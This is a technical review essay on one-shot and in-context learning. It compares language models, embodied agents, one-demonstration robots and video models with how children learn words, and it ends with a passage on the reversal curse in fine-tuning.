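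The researchers then altered the objects step by step and asked the models and 30 human participants whether the name still applied. Changes in shape affected the answers of both groups more than changes in texture did, but the models accepted the name for many altered objects where people rejected it. A test that checks only whether a learner recognises further examples would miss this difference.

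A stronger test would include cases where the new concept and the nearest familiar one lead to different answers. Suppose a woman wears a new dress on Friday and again on Saturday. If "estrenar" means "wear for the first time", the word applies only to Friday, but a model that treats it as "wear" will apply it to both days. Researchers would also need to ask the same questions without a definition, to check whether other clues give away the answer, and with the meaning written out in place of the word, to check that the model can do the reasoning. Swapping the invented words between meanings would show whether their spelling or tokens had helped the model.

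Even a model that passed this test would have built the concept from parts it already knew, since a definition has to use familiar words. The same is true of a person who learns a word from a dictionary. To find out whether a model can learn a concept that isn't a combination of familiar ones, researchers would have to teach the concept through examples and control the training data. The Chimera collection, which Wang and colleagues used in another test, comes closer to this because it presents its 33 invented concepts through example sentences. Each concept mixes two real ones, such as a cello and a bagpipe. But each sentence originally described only one of the two, so a model could do well by guessing "cello" without combining them.

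Experiments with children often leave the same question open. The children who heard "chromium", for example, could presumably already see that olive differed from other colours.

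## Agents and robots that are shown something once

A language model that reads a definition of "dax" only has to produce more text, whereas a child who hears the word has to see which object it refers to, remember that object and recognise it from another angle. Researchers have given simulated agents problems like the child's, and have tested whether robots can copy an action after one demonstration. Most of these systems can use a single example because their developers trained them to, but two results from 2026 suggest that such training isn't always necessary.

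### Learning a name in a simulated room

GPT-3 had shown one-shot learning in text. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (2020), Hill, Tieleman and colleagues tried to get the same from an agent that sees and moves. The agent was a neural network that controlled a body in a simulated 3D room. At each step, it received the pixels of its own view and some text, and chose one of 46 actions.

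Each episode had two phases. In the discovery phase, the room contained three household objects, such as a cup, a teddy bear and a vase, and the agent had to go and look at each one. When it did, it earned a reward of 0.1 and the program displayed a sentence such as "This is a dax". Once the agent had seen all three names, or after 30 seconds, the program moved the agent and the objects to random places. The instruction phase then began with an order such as "Pick up a dax". The agent earned a reward of 1 for lifting the right object, and the episode ended if it lifted a wrong one.

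The program assigned the nonsense names at random in every episode, so the cup might be a "dax" in one episode and a "blicket" in the next. A name stored in the weights would be useless in later episodes. A standard recurrent network learned to follow the instructions when objects had permanent names such as "cup" and "chair", but it did not reliably beat chance when the names changed.

Hill and colleagues therefore gave the agent an external memory. At each step, it stored the text it was reading as a key and its view of the room as the matching value. On reading "Pick up a dax", it could form a query similar to the key for "This is a dax" and retrieve what it had been looking at when it read that sentence. The memory returned the $k$ entries whose keys best matched the query and weighted each stored view $v_j$ by its share of the similarity, $\hat{s}_j$:

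$$m_j = \hat{s}_j\, v_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat{s}_j = 1$$

The network then combined these weighted views and used the result to choose its next action.

The memory was not enough by itself. The researchers also added a reconstruction loss, which penalised the agent during training if it couldn't reproduce the current image and text from its internal summary of them. The table shows the share of correct choices after a billion training steps, averaged over five runs. Picking one of the three objects at random would give 0.33.

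| Type of memory | Without reconstruction loss | With reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network only | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| External memory that mixes text and vision | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Transformer | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| External memory with text as keys and vision as values | 0.33 | 0.98 |

Without the reconstruction loss, every design stayed at chance. The rewards probably gave the network too little guidance on what to store, because the reward for lifting the right object came only at the end of an episode and the agent could earn the smaller rewards for visiting objects without remembering any names. The scores of 0.61 and 0.64 are averages of very different runs, some of which may have learned the task while others failed.

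The transformer probably did as well as the purpose-built memory because its attention layers can learn the same arrangement, with keys based on text and values based on images. When both memories were cut to 100 steps, about the length of one episode, the transformer's average fell to 0.73, while the purpose-built memory's stayed at 0.98.

### New objects, larger groups and other examples of a kind

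Hill and colleagues then tested trained agents, with their weights fixed, over thousands of episodes. An agent that had trained on 20 objects was almost perfect with 10 it had never seen. Performance on new objects dropped substantially only when every training episode had used the same three objects (a boat, a book and a bottle).

The agent was less accurate with larger groups of objects. After training with three objects at a time, it chose the correct one about 70% of the time from five and 50% from eight. Guessing would give 20% and 12.5%, so it was still using the names, but it had partly adapted to groups of three. Training with more objects in the room reduced the drop in accuracy.

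In a harder test, the program named one object from an unfamiliar category and then asked for a different object from that category. The agent got about 55% right, where guessing would give 33%. Accuracy rose to 88% when the training episodes had also required the agent to extend each name to a second object.

The agent was told each object's name once, but it stored several views of the object while moving. It did better with new objects and new categories when it could retrieve more than one of those views. Children in fast-mapping experiments also see an object from several angles while they hear its name.

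The agent could combine a new name with words it already knew. In one test, it had to put a newly named object on a bed or in a box. In training, it had lifted and placed objects with ordinary names, but had only lifted objects with new names. It still scored well above chance, and it was nearly perfect when its training also included placing newly named objects.

The results were less reliable in a second simulator, where the agent chose between two objects. It averaged 80% on training objects and 65% on new ones, but the five runs varied so much that the 65% is only weak evidence that it did better than guessing.

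Hill and colleagues trained their agent directly for one-shot learning, whereas GPT-3's developers trained it only to predict text. The agent practised the same kind of problem for a billion steps, with an extra reward for looking at the objects. Without that reward, it learned the task only when the researchers rewarded it for seeking out new sights and words. Its success shows that a network can learn a name within an episode, but not that this ability would develop without such training.

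However, the experiment gives cleaner evidence of learning than GPT-3's sentences about a "farduddle", because the agent couldn't have known the names beforehand or found the right object by remembering where that object had been. The experiment did not test retention, because the objects got new names in every episode.

### Four robots that work from one demonstration

Developers usually teach a robot by collecting many demonstrations of a task and training a network to imitate them. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) reports that several large systems needed an average of 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. The paper's system, MT3, stores one demonstration of each task and replays the most suitable one.

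Other systems put the demonstration in a network's context, like an example in a prompt. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) does this with a network called Behavior Prompting Policy (BPP). Skild AI's *Introducing S1* and Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, both from August 2026, describe larger commercial models that do the same. The figures for these two models come from the companies themselves.

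| System | Test | Result with one demonstration | Comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT3 | 1,000 everyday tasks, each demonstrated once | 78% success | 68% on 100 tasks with objects it had no demonstration for | Dreczkowski and colleagues (university) |
| BPP | New two-step sequences of familiar actions, in simulation | 10.7% to 20.8% better than with an instruction in words | – | Patel and colleagues (universities) |
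| S1 | Tasks absent from training | 66% of steps | 9% with an instruction in words | Skild AI (company) |
| GEN-1.5 | Ten short tasks, such as opening a jar | 59% success | 83% after a little extra training | Generalist AI (company) |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, because the tasks and the definitions of success differ. The tasks also vary widely in how much they resemble what each system had already learned.

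### Finding a demonstration and replaying it

MT3 divides a task into moving the robot's hand into position and then handling the object. The demonstration records only the handling. Given an instruction, MT3 uses the words to find stored demonstrations of the right action, then picks the one whose object is closest in shape and position to the object in front of the robot. It calculates how the object's position differs from that in the demonstration, moves the hand to the corresponding starting point and repeats the recorded movements.

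MT3 uses words to help select a stored experience, as Hill and colleagues' agent does, but MT3's stored experience includes the movements themselves. MT3 doesn't train on the new demonstration, though it relies on networks that had already learned to pick out objects and compare their shapes. The demonstration stays in storage when the robot moves on to another task, whereas a network that holds a demonstration only in its context would lose it.

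Recording all 1,000 demonstrations took 17 hours. For the tests, the researchers moved the objects, turned them by up to 45 degrees, varied the lighting and added 5 to 20 other items to the scene. They ran each task twice. The 78% success rate is for tasks that someone had demonstrated, so the robot mainly had to adapt to a new position. For the other 100 tasks, it had to use a demonstration recorded with a different object.

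In a smaller comparison, MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than a conventional imitation network did with 50. But the conventional network gained more from additional data, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake MT3 eventually.

Replaying a movement works best when small errors don't matter. MT3 succeeded more than 80% of the time on tasks such as wiping, stirring and placing, but did poorly at putting a plug into a socket, which requires millimetre precision. It sometimes failed to detect a kettle's spout and moved as if the kettle faced the other way. MT3 couldn't correct a movement once it had started, and it couldn't blend two demonstrations when a task needed a movement between the two.

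### Following a demonstration in the context

BPP can adjust its movements as it works. Its prompt contains the camera images, positions and movements from one demonstration, which a person can record using a handheld gripper with an iPhone attached. During training, the network received one demonstration of a task and had to predict the movements in other demonstrations of the same task, where the objects were in different places. In the tests, its weights stayed fixed when it received a new demonstration.

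In one experiment, Patel and colleagues trained BPP on 2,000 computer-generated drawings and then gave it one demonstration of each of 50 drawings by people. It had to reproduce each drawing on a simulated board at a different angle. Its error was 80.7% lower than that of a similar network that saw only the finished drawing. On a real robot, its error was 47.9% lower. The researchers suspect that the error measure made the other network look better than it was in the robot test, because unrecognisable strokes could score moderately well if they covered roughly the right area.

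As BPP drew, its attention followed the part of the demonstration that matched its progress. When the researchers erased some of the drawing halfway through, its attention jumped back to the matching part and then moved forward again. An induction head also finds an earlier match and uses what came after it, but BPP had to adapt the next movement to the angle of the board.

BPP needed a detailed demonstration. It drew less accurately when the prompt left out the movements or included less than one image per second. But it tolerated some flaws, and adding three pauses to the demonstration raised the error by only 24%.

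For a fixed total number of demonstrations, training worked better when they were spread across many drawings, with a few demonstrations of each, than when they were concentrated on a few drawings. Performance on new drawings kept improving up to about 1,000 training drawings. This fits the experiments with handwritten characters, in which networks trained on more characters relied more on the context.

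A robot trained on only three tasks followed demonstrations less reliably than instructions in words. The researchers taught it three ways to fold a sweater and tested each 25 times. It succeeded in 96%, 100% and 100% of attempts when instructed in words, and in 76%, 100% and 60% when shown a demonstration. In all ten failures on the last fold, the robot performed all or part of a different fold it had learned. It could evidently make the movements but had not recognised which fold the demonstration showed.

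Patel and colleagues also list the training tasks closest to each new kitchen task in their simulations, which shows how new these tasks were. For example, BPP had never turned on the stove and then put the bowl on it. But it had turned on the stove and then put the bowl on a plate, and it had put the bowl on a stove that was already on.

On two-step tasks like this, a demonstration improved success by 10.7% compared with an instruction in words. The advantage grew to 20.8% when the researchers removed from training the examples of second steps performed alone. A single demonstration helped BPP combine familiar actions in a new order. The researchers leave open whether a demonstration could teach the robot an entirely new action.

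### Larger models and less familiar tasks

Skild reports that S1 can learn new actions as well as new sequences. Skild trained S1 on recordings where only a demonstration identified the task, and compared it with a similar model that received written instructions. With 1,000 hours of training data, S1 completed 43% of steps on familiar tasks, compared with 53% for the other model. The sweater experiment showed the same weakness when there were few training tasks. With 100,000 hours, S1 completed 66% of steps on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9% for the other model.

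Skild also trained the other model further on the unfamiliar tasks. That model needed about 380 demonstrations to match S1's performance with one, and it reached 86% with 2,000.

These figures count individual steps, and a person stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt the rest of the task. The success rate on whole tasks without help could be much lower. For example, a robot with an independent 66% chance of success at each step would finish a ten-step task less than 2% of the time. This is only an illustration, since some steps are easier than others and S1 sometimes tries again after a mistake.

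S1's unfamiliar tasks included potting a plant, cooking a pancake and making pour-over coffee, some of which took up to ten minutes. The robot began potting the plant 11 minutes after a person started recording the demonstration. Skild says digging into soil and flipping a pancake were new actions for S1, which would go beyond the recombinations in BPP's tests. But Skild doesn't list the closest tasks in S1's training data, so it is hard to judge how new these actions were.

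S1 apparently picked up the purpose of a demonstration rather than just repeating what it saw, at least in the selected cases described here. In one, a person watered a plant with a watering can, and S1, which had only a cup of water, used the cup. In another, the person dropped an egg too early and made a mess, but S1 performed the same step with a controlled movement.

GEN-1.5's tasks were shorter. It was shown demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds, such as someone unzipping a pouch or taking money out of a wallet, and then succeeded 59% of the time on average. Generalist did not choose the tasks to be far from the training data, and it describes this prompting as closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows" than to ordinary training. The 83% success rate is not a result of in-context learning, because it came after ten training steps on about 50 demonstrations per task, which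 changed the weights.

Generalist gives no success rate for the same ten tasks without a demonstration. A robot in front of a closed jar might try to open it anyway, so we don't know how much of the 59% is due to the demonstration. Patel and colleagues avoided this problem in the sweater experiment by starting every task with the same unfolded sweater, so the robot couldn't tell from the scene which fold to make.

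### Whether robots must be trained for this

Paxton (2026) argues in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that learning from a prompt does not seem to arise naturally in robots the way it does in language models. He writes that developers often have to train robots specifically to use earlier video.

Most of the evidence fits this. Hill and colleagues, Patel and colleagues and Skild all trained their systems to use an example from the context. *In-Context Imitation Learning* (2024) describes an earlier robot model whose developers also designed its data and training to do this. A language model's ability to learn from text doesn't automatically carry over to a robot either. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study in which language models controlled robots directly and did no better overall when given one demonstration.

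GEN-1.5 is the main counterexample. Generalist trained it on randomly chosen stretches of continuous recordings from homes, warehouses, factories and other places, without adding demonstrations as prompts. In tests, the recording jumped from the demonstration to a new scene. Training included no such jumps, but the model could often do the task.

Generalist offers two hypotheses. Its recordings may contain the same bursts and rare items that led the character networks to use their context. The repetition in physical work may also help, because a model that has just been shown someone packing one box can better predict how they will pack the next. If either is right, ordinary recordings would provide an outer loop for GEN-1.5, much as text did for GPT-3.

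Such a case is consistent with Paxton's claim that developers "often" need to use special training. Training the same model on the same recordings, with and without demonstration prompts, would directly test whether it needs special training to follow demonstrations. Skild instead compared demonstrations with words, which shows only that demonstrations are useful.

### Video models that improve with examples

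Researchers at Google DeepMind found a similar ability in models that generate video. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) tested Veo 3 on 62 visual tasks without giving it any examples. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) then tested Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 with examples, without changing the models' weights or design.

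They invented one task so that the models were unlikely to have met it in training. It scrambles the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which range from 0 to 255:

$$r_{\text{new}} = 255 - b, \qquad g_{\text{new}} = g, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = (r + 128) \bmod 256$$

A reddish pixel with the values (200, 50, 30), for example, becomes (225, 50, 72). The prompt always described this rule in words, but without an example, Omni's output was about as far from the correct picture as the original was. The researchers tried 32 ways of arranging the prompt for still images, such as separate files or tiles in a grid. A single example lowered the error in 31 of them, and four examples did better than a single example in 28 of them. With video, four examples did better than a single example in only 20 of 32 arrangements.

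However, the prompt already stated the rule, so the example may mainly have helped Omni carry it out rather than learn it. A finished picture alone, which shows the result but doesn't directly show how each original colour changed, helped nearly as much as a pair of pictures showing the change. Similarly, much of the benefit that Min and colleagues' language models got from examples came from seeing the possible answers rather than the correct pairings.

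Examples also helped on most of eight other tasks, but in different ways. In one, the models had to colour each surface in a video by the direction it faced, and only the examples showed which colour stood for which direction. One example gave most of the improvement, which suggests it mainly clarified the format. In another, the models had to predict how a grid of cells would change under a fixed rule, and Omni improved more gradually as it received more examples. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a possible sign of task learning, but note that such a trend alone can't show whether a model is learning a task or recognising it.

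The gains were less consistent on tasks that required reasoning, and extra examples sometimes made the results worse. When the models had to predict which container a rolling ball would land in, they did best with two or three examples. The models sometimes mixed details from several examples, and because the frame size was fixed, adding examples left fewer pixels for the problem. Even with examples, they did not match specialised vision models.

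These results show that a non-language model can benefit from an example without researchers adapting it first. The ability may not have come from ordinary video alone, because both models already let users supply reference images and videos, and their developers may have trained them to follow such references. Hochlehnert and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they ask whether repeated patterns in the training data could explain the ability.

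Unlike a video model, a robot also has to turn what it has seen into movements and correct them when an object slips or rotates. GEN-1.5 is therefore more direct evidence that robots can gain this ability without special training, but the evidence is one company's results on ten short tasks.

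## Vocabulary growth in children and in language models

A two-year-old who picks the right object for a new name has already heard more than ten million words. GPT-3 had been trained on over ten thousand times as many before it wrote its sentence about a "farduddle". What either learns from one example depends on this earlier experience. Children also get better at learning words as they grow, but recent experiments suggest that small language models do not.

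### How much language each learner receives

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a child hears about 561,000 words a month. The estimate is based on transcripts of 42 children, who heard an average of 1,537 words an hour from adults, and assumes 12 waking hours a day. At that rate, a child has heard about 20 million words by age three. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) estimates that most children hear no more than 100 million words by age 12, compared with about 10 trillion in the training data of Meta's Llama models.

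On those figures, the model gets 100,000 times as much language as the child. Other estimates range from a thousand to a million times, partly because they compare different models and different ages. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 3,000 times the 100 million words a 12-year-old has encountered. But children speak well long before 12, and 10 trillion words is about 500,000 times what a three-year-old has heard.

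### A model of vocabulary growth

Frank treats each word as a bucket and each time the child hears it as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. The question is whether the drops stay the same size. The probability that child $i$ says word $j$ depends on the child's ability $\theta_i$ and the word's difficulty $\delta_j$:

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}}{1 + e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}}, \qquad \theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log\frac{t}{a_0} + \log H$$

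Here $t$ is the child's age, $a_0$ is a reference age of 18 months, and $H$ is the number of waking hours in a month, which is the same for everyone. $\xi_i$ is how efficiently the child learns at the reference age, and $\kappa_i$ is how quickly ability grows with age. The odds of saying a word, $P/(1-P)$, are proportional to $t^{\kappa_i}$. If $\kappa_i$ is 1, each month of listening adds the same amount to the odds, and if it is greater than 1, later months add more.

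Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a certain word at 18 months. The table shows how that chance would grow with a κ of 1 and with a κ of 11.5, Frank's estimate for one of the English datasets.

| Age in months | κ = 1 | κ = 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10% | 10% |
| 21 | 11% | 40% |
| 24 | 13% | 75% |
| 30 | 16% | 98% |

Frank fitted the formula to five sets of records covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child's parents had completed a standard checklist at least three times, marking the words the child said. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ fixed at 1, the formula fitted far worse and implied that children would not say some of the checklist words until age 21.

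Frank also used the records of 371 Norwegian children to predict each child's next checklist. Given five earlier checklists, the formula with acceleration predicted better than the one without it for 92% of the children. Limiting the analysis to a narrower range of easy or hard words changed κ little.

### Fewer exposures for later words

The formula also gives the age at which half of all children say a word. To estimate how many times children hear a word before saying it, Frank multiplied this age in months by the number of words a child hears each month and by the word's share of speech to children. A child would hear a word that makes up one in every 10,000 about 56 times a month, or 1,100 times by 20 months. For nouns, verbs and function words alike, children had heard the later-learned words far fewer times before saying them. Frank gives the example of a toddler who hears "book" thousands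 of times before saying it, and a preschooler who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeats it the next day.

The decline is good evidence that older children can learn a word from few exposures, but weaker evidence that younger children need thousands. The estimated ages of learning range only from 14 to 35 months, so the large differences in exposure come mostly from how common the words are. A toddler may also understand "book" for months before she can say it, and the calculation counts every time she hears the word in the meantime. The single-exposure experiments avoid this problem by testing whether a child can pick out the object.

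### The same measurement in language models

To test whether language models also speed up, Frank trained small GPT-2 networks, each with 124 million weights, on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children. That is close to the number of words a three-year-old has heard. He then measured the probability the networks gave to each of 609 checklist words in places where that word came next. As a network trains, its surprisal for a word (the negative logarithm of this probability) falls along an S-shaped curve. The steepness of this curve, plotted against the logarithm of the amount of text, is comparable to κ.

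The networks' κ values clustered around 1, meaning their vocabulary growth did not accelerate. The networks had gone through the same text up to 20 times, which a child can't do, so Frank also trained 180 separate networks on amounts of text ranging from 500,000 to 24 million words. These showed no acceleration either. Fitting the same kind of curve to the children's records still gave much higher values, so the difference doesn't come from using two methods. The children also varied far more in κ than the networks, even when the networks trained on different kinds of text.

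This matches a known pattern in how a language model's loss $L$ falls with the amount of training text $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that no amount of text can remove, and $B$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results. For Frank's networks, $\beta$ was about 0.32. Each doubling of the text therefore reduced the loss above $E$ by about 20%, whether from one million words to two million or from 12 million to 24 million. On a corresponding measure, children's returns increased with age.

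### Why children might speed up

Frank suggests two kinds of explanation. One is that children's memory improves and they recognise words faster, so they can get more from each sentence. The other is that they learn how to learn, as the words they already know and their attention to shape make later names easier to work out.

Changes in what children hear seem a less likely cause. In four sets of recordings, the amount of adult speech hardly changed with the child's age, and Frank cites evidence that parents do not usually fit their language closely to a child's level. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) found no special benefit from training a model on children's input in its natural order, from simpler to more complex speech (*Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*). This is only indirect evidence about children, who might benefit from an order that a language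 model can't use.

The growth formula can't separate these explanations because it uses age as a proxy for experience. A child of 30 months has heard more words than one of 18 months, but she also has a more mature brain and better control of her mouth. A GPT-2 network keeps the same structure throughout training. Part of the difference in κ may therefore come from children's maturation rather than from a difference in how children and models learn from language.

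The records also add some uncertainty, because parents' reports of what a child says depend on the child's pronunciation and on what the parents notice, while a network only has to give a word a higher probability. Frank also points out that the evidence rests on how well the formula fits, since he did not test the effect of changing anything in children's lives.

κ measures only learning in the weights, which is its most important limit for studying one-shot learning. A network could gain knowledge at a steady rate during training and still use a new word after reading it once in its context. Frank notes that in-context learning usually appears only after far more text than a child hears, though the small networks that Wang and colleagues trained to learn words needed only about as much as a child hears in a year. A closer comparison would test saved versions of one model from different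 points in training and count how many sentences each needed before it could use a new word. If later versions needed fewer, the model would be getting faster at learning new words in a way that κ does not measure.

### Words learned from one child's recordings

Another way to study the gap is to train a network only on what one child saw and heard. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover about 1% of the child's waking hours and yielded 600,000 images and 37,500 transcribed utterances, such as "You want to pour that in the bucket?"

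One part of the network turned each image into a vector, and another did the same for each utterance. Training brought together the vectors of images and utterances that occurred at the same time and pushed the others apart. For $N$ pairs, half of the loss is:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{v_i \cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{v_i \cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for an image, $u_i$ is the vector for the utterance paired with it, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss favours close matches. The other half of the loss measures how well the network matches each utterance to its image. The training data did not label which word in an utterance referred to which object.

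In the tests, the network received a word and chose among four images, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. One test used 22 things in images from the child's videos, and the other used 64 things photographed on a white background. The table compares the network with two weakened versions and with CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million images and captions from the web.

| Model | Child's own surroundings | White background |
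|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with utterances paired with the wrong images | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with an untrained image part | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The network's performance fell to about chance when the researchers broke the pairing between words and objects, so it had learned from the two occurring together. It did nearly as well as CLIP in the child's surroundings, but only sometimes recognised the same kinds of object elsewhere. It also mistakenly linked "hand" with sand, because the parents spoke about the child's hand mainly when the child was playing in sand.

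Vong and colleagues conclude that a general learning method can begin to learn words without built-in assumptions about what words mean. The experiment supports this, but the child helped determine what the network saw, because the camera pointed where the child turned, often towards something a parent was talking about. The network also worked from written words and went through the recordings many times. The researchers estimate that many early words could be learned from ten to a hundred natural examples, which is fast for a language model but still many more than one exposure.

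In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children. Separate networks learned words from each child's recordings, and differences between the recordings affected the results more than differences in the networks' design did.

### Whether seeing explains the gap

Children see the things that people talk about, while a model trained only on text does not, which may help explain why children learn words from less language. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that images helped networks learn some aspects of word meaning from small amounts of text. With more text, networks trained without images did as well or better.

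Sight can't be essential to learning a language from little input, because blind children do it too. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) cites research showing that they learn grammar on the same timeline as sighted children and use "look", "see" and colour words appropriately from an early age. They know fewer words for things that people can see but not touch, such as the moon, though individual children vary. Touch, sound and other people might make up for the lack of sight.

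### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge is a research contest that tests how much a language model can learn from no more than 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, held in 2023, which drew more than 30 entries. The winning models did better than models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests, which covered grammar, language tasks and generalisation. They used a more efficient network design called LTG-BERT. Training on shorter passages also helped, as did having a small model learn from one already trained. Many entrants tried to imitate how children learn by ordering the text by difficulty, mostly without success.

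Models therefore don't need a large part of the extra text to gain the abilities these tests cover. The trillions of words used to train a current model also teach it programming, law and many languages, which no child learns. But the winning models still needed tens of millions of words, and a good final score doesn't show whether they learned new words faster as training progressed. The second round added a track for models trained on both text and images. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) still describes children as far more efficient learners than language models.

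### Pretraining as a childhood

All these comparisons match pretraining, a model's long initial training on text, with a child's early years. If that match is right, language models learn very slowly. But if pretraining also corresponds to the evolution that came before the child, the gap is much weaker evidence of how well a model learns, because nobody knows how to count the experience that evolution drew on.

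Training a language model can be compared to childhood because both the model and the child start with no language and learn one from examples. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which a model's internal representations changed during training from features found in children's brains to ones found only in adults'. It also cites a study that prompted fully trained models to write like children of different ages, but this shows only that a model can imitate a child. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) notes that most researchers compare fully trained models with adults and do not check whether partly trained models resemble children of increasing age. Frank's study did check this, and found that the pace of word learning in models did not match that in children.

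### Pretraining as evolution

In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, places pretraining between human evolution and human learning. He reasons that a model's weights start out random, while a newborn's brain already has specialised regions connected to particular senses. The model therefore has to learn from text what the child inherits. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) draws a simpler parallel, comparing changes to the weights to evolution and in-context learning to adaptation within a lifetime.

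In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) tried to build the division between evolution and learning into a model. An outer loop representing evolution produced a pattern of connections, and a network that inherited this pattern then trained on 100 million tokens. It did as well as or better than two closely matched networks, both on language tasks and in how closely it resembled human behaviour and brain activity. Kotar and Tuckute describe the work as preliminary.

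Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, went further and trained a network on 150 billion symbols that contained no human language. They generated each training sequence with a randomly built program whose output shared some statistical properties with text, such as a few very common symbols and many rare ones. No program appeared twice, so the network could improve only by getting better at working out an unfamiliar pattern from its context.

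With its weights fixed, the network then processed Wikipedia text in six languages. At the start it needed 8 bits to encode each byte, which is no better than guessing at random among the 256 possible bytes. After a million bytes it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, equivalent to choosing among about two to five equally likely bytes. By Frank's estimate, a child hears the equivalent of a million bytes of English in less than two weeks.

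This is good evidence that a long outer loop can produce a network that learns languages quickly without teaching it any particular language. However, the network learned to predict bytes, and there was no sign that it understood them. Some information about language also reached the network indirectly, because the researchers chose the settings of their random programs according to how well networks trained on those programs did with real languages.

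The same experiment shows the problem with equating ordinary pretraining with evolution. Children inherit an ability to learn languages but no words, whereas GPT-3 learned English vocabulary and the names of capital cities during pretraining. Amodei's view that pretraining falls between evolution and human learning therefore fits better than evolution alone. But his view is hard to test, because almost any difference between a model and a child could fit it.

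### What in-context learning corresponds to

If pretraining covers both evolution and years of learning, then in-context learning naturally corresponds to what a child does on hearing a new word. In both cases, a learner with a lot of earlier experience uses one example immediately. The comparison is especially close for two-year-olds, because they often forget a new name within minutes.

A child's quick guess at a word's meaning can grow into lasting knowledge, which a model's guess can't do while its weights are fixed. However, a context can hold far more than a person can keep in mind. A million tokens is roughly what a child hears in a month, and a model can look back at any of it exactly. Amodei therefore places in-context learning between human short-term and long-term learning.

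Patel objected that if models can learn so well from context, companies should not need to build special training for skills such as using a particular office program. Amodei answered that the training is meant to give models broad practice that carries over to other tasks, as happened when developers moved from narrow collections of text to the whole web. This is a reason to vary the training, but it doesn't explain why a good learner needs so much of it.

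### Gopnik's objection to both comparisons

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and three co-authors argued in *Large AI Models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that language models are, like writing, print and libraries, ways for people to use what others have found out. She rejects the idea that a language model is a learner at some stage of a human life. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded in October 2025, she contrasts this use of others' discoveries with how children learn. She describes her son, at age two, trying to eat an avocado with a spoon. He learned what spoons and avocados do by banging it, turning it over and trying other things that got no food into his mouth.

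On this view, a child's examples are different in kind from a model's. A child chooses what to try next and sees the result, which can separate a cause from a coincidence, while a model learns from text that records the results of other people's experiments. Gopnik also thinks caregivers matter because a child who is safe and fed can risk trying things that don't work. If so, social life helps children learn in ways beyond supplying sentences. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* similarly suggests that the responses children get in conversation could explain part of the gap between children and models.

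The interviewer, Tyler Cowen, objected that reasoning models prove theorems and make discoveries that were not on the internet. Gopnik replied that they reproduce patterns of reasoning found in text. That reply has become harder to defend, because AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Her point about exploration is separate, since a proof doesn't require finding out how physical objects behave. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she said that a system that explored the world by itself and changed its mind as a result would be more like a two-year-old.

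Gopnik's own later research compares how people and machines explore. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents explored a game similar to Minecraft. In all three groups, the variety of situations that players reached rose quickly and then levelled off, while their influence over the game kept growing. Artificial systems can therefore explore, though the human players were much older than children learning their first words. Gopnik's argument applies best to models that learn only from text, and less well to agents that act and learn from the results.

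## The same information in the prompt and in the weights

A developer can give a language model a new fact by putting it in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on it, which changes the weights. Fine-tuning lasts longer because the model keeps what it learned after the prompt is gone. But when researchers compare the two methods using the same information, models can often do more with it when it is in the prompt.

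### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, including 30 that put the description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact was worded in 30 ways. The model then gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. For facts whose training sentences began with the name, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one when given the description. The researchers also trained the model on other facts in both orders, in case it would learn the pattern, but this didn't help.

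A model that has the sentence in its prompt can answer both questions. The difference comes from what training rewards. Leaving out the words in between, the loss for a sentence in which $A$ comes before $B$ is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(A) - \log p(B \mid A)$$

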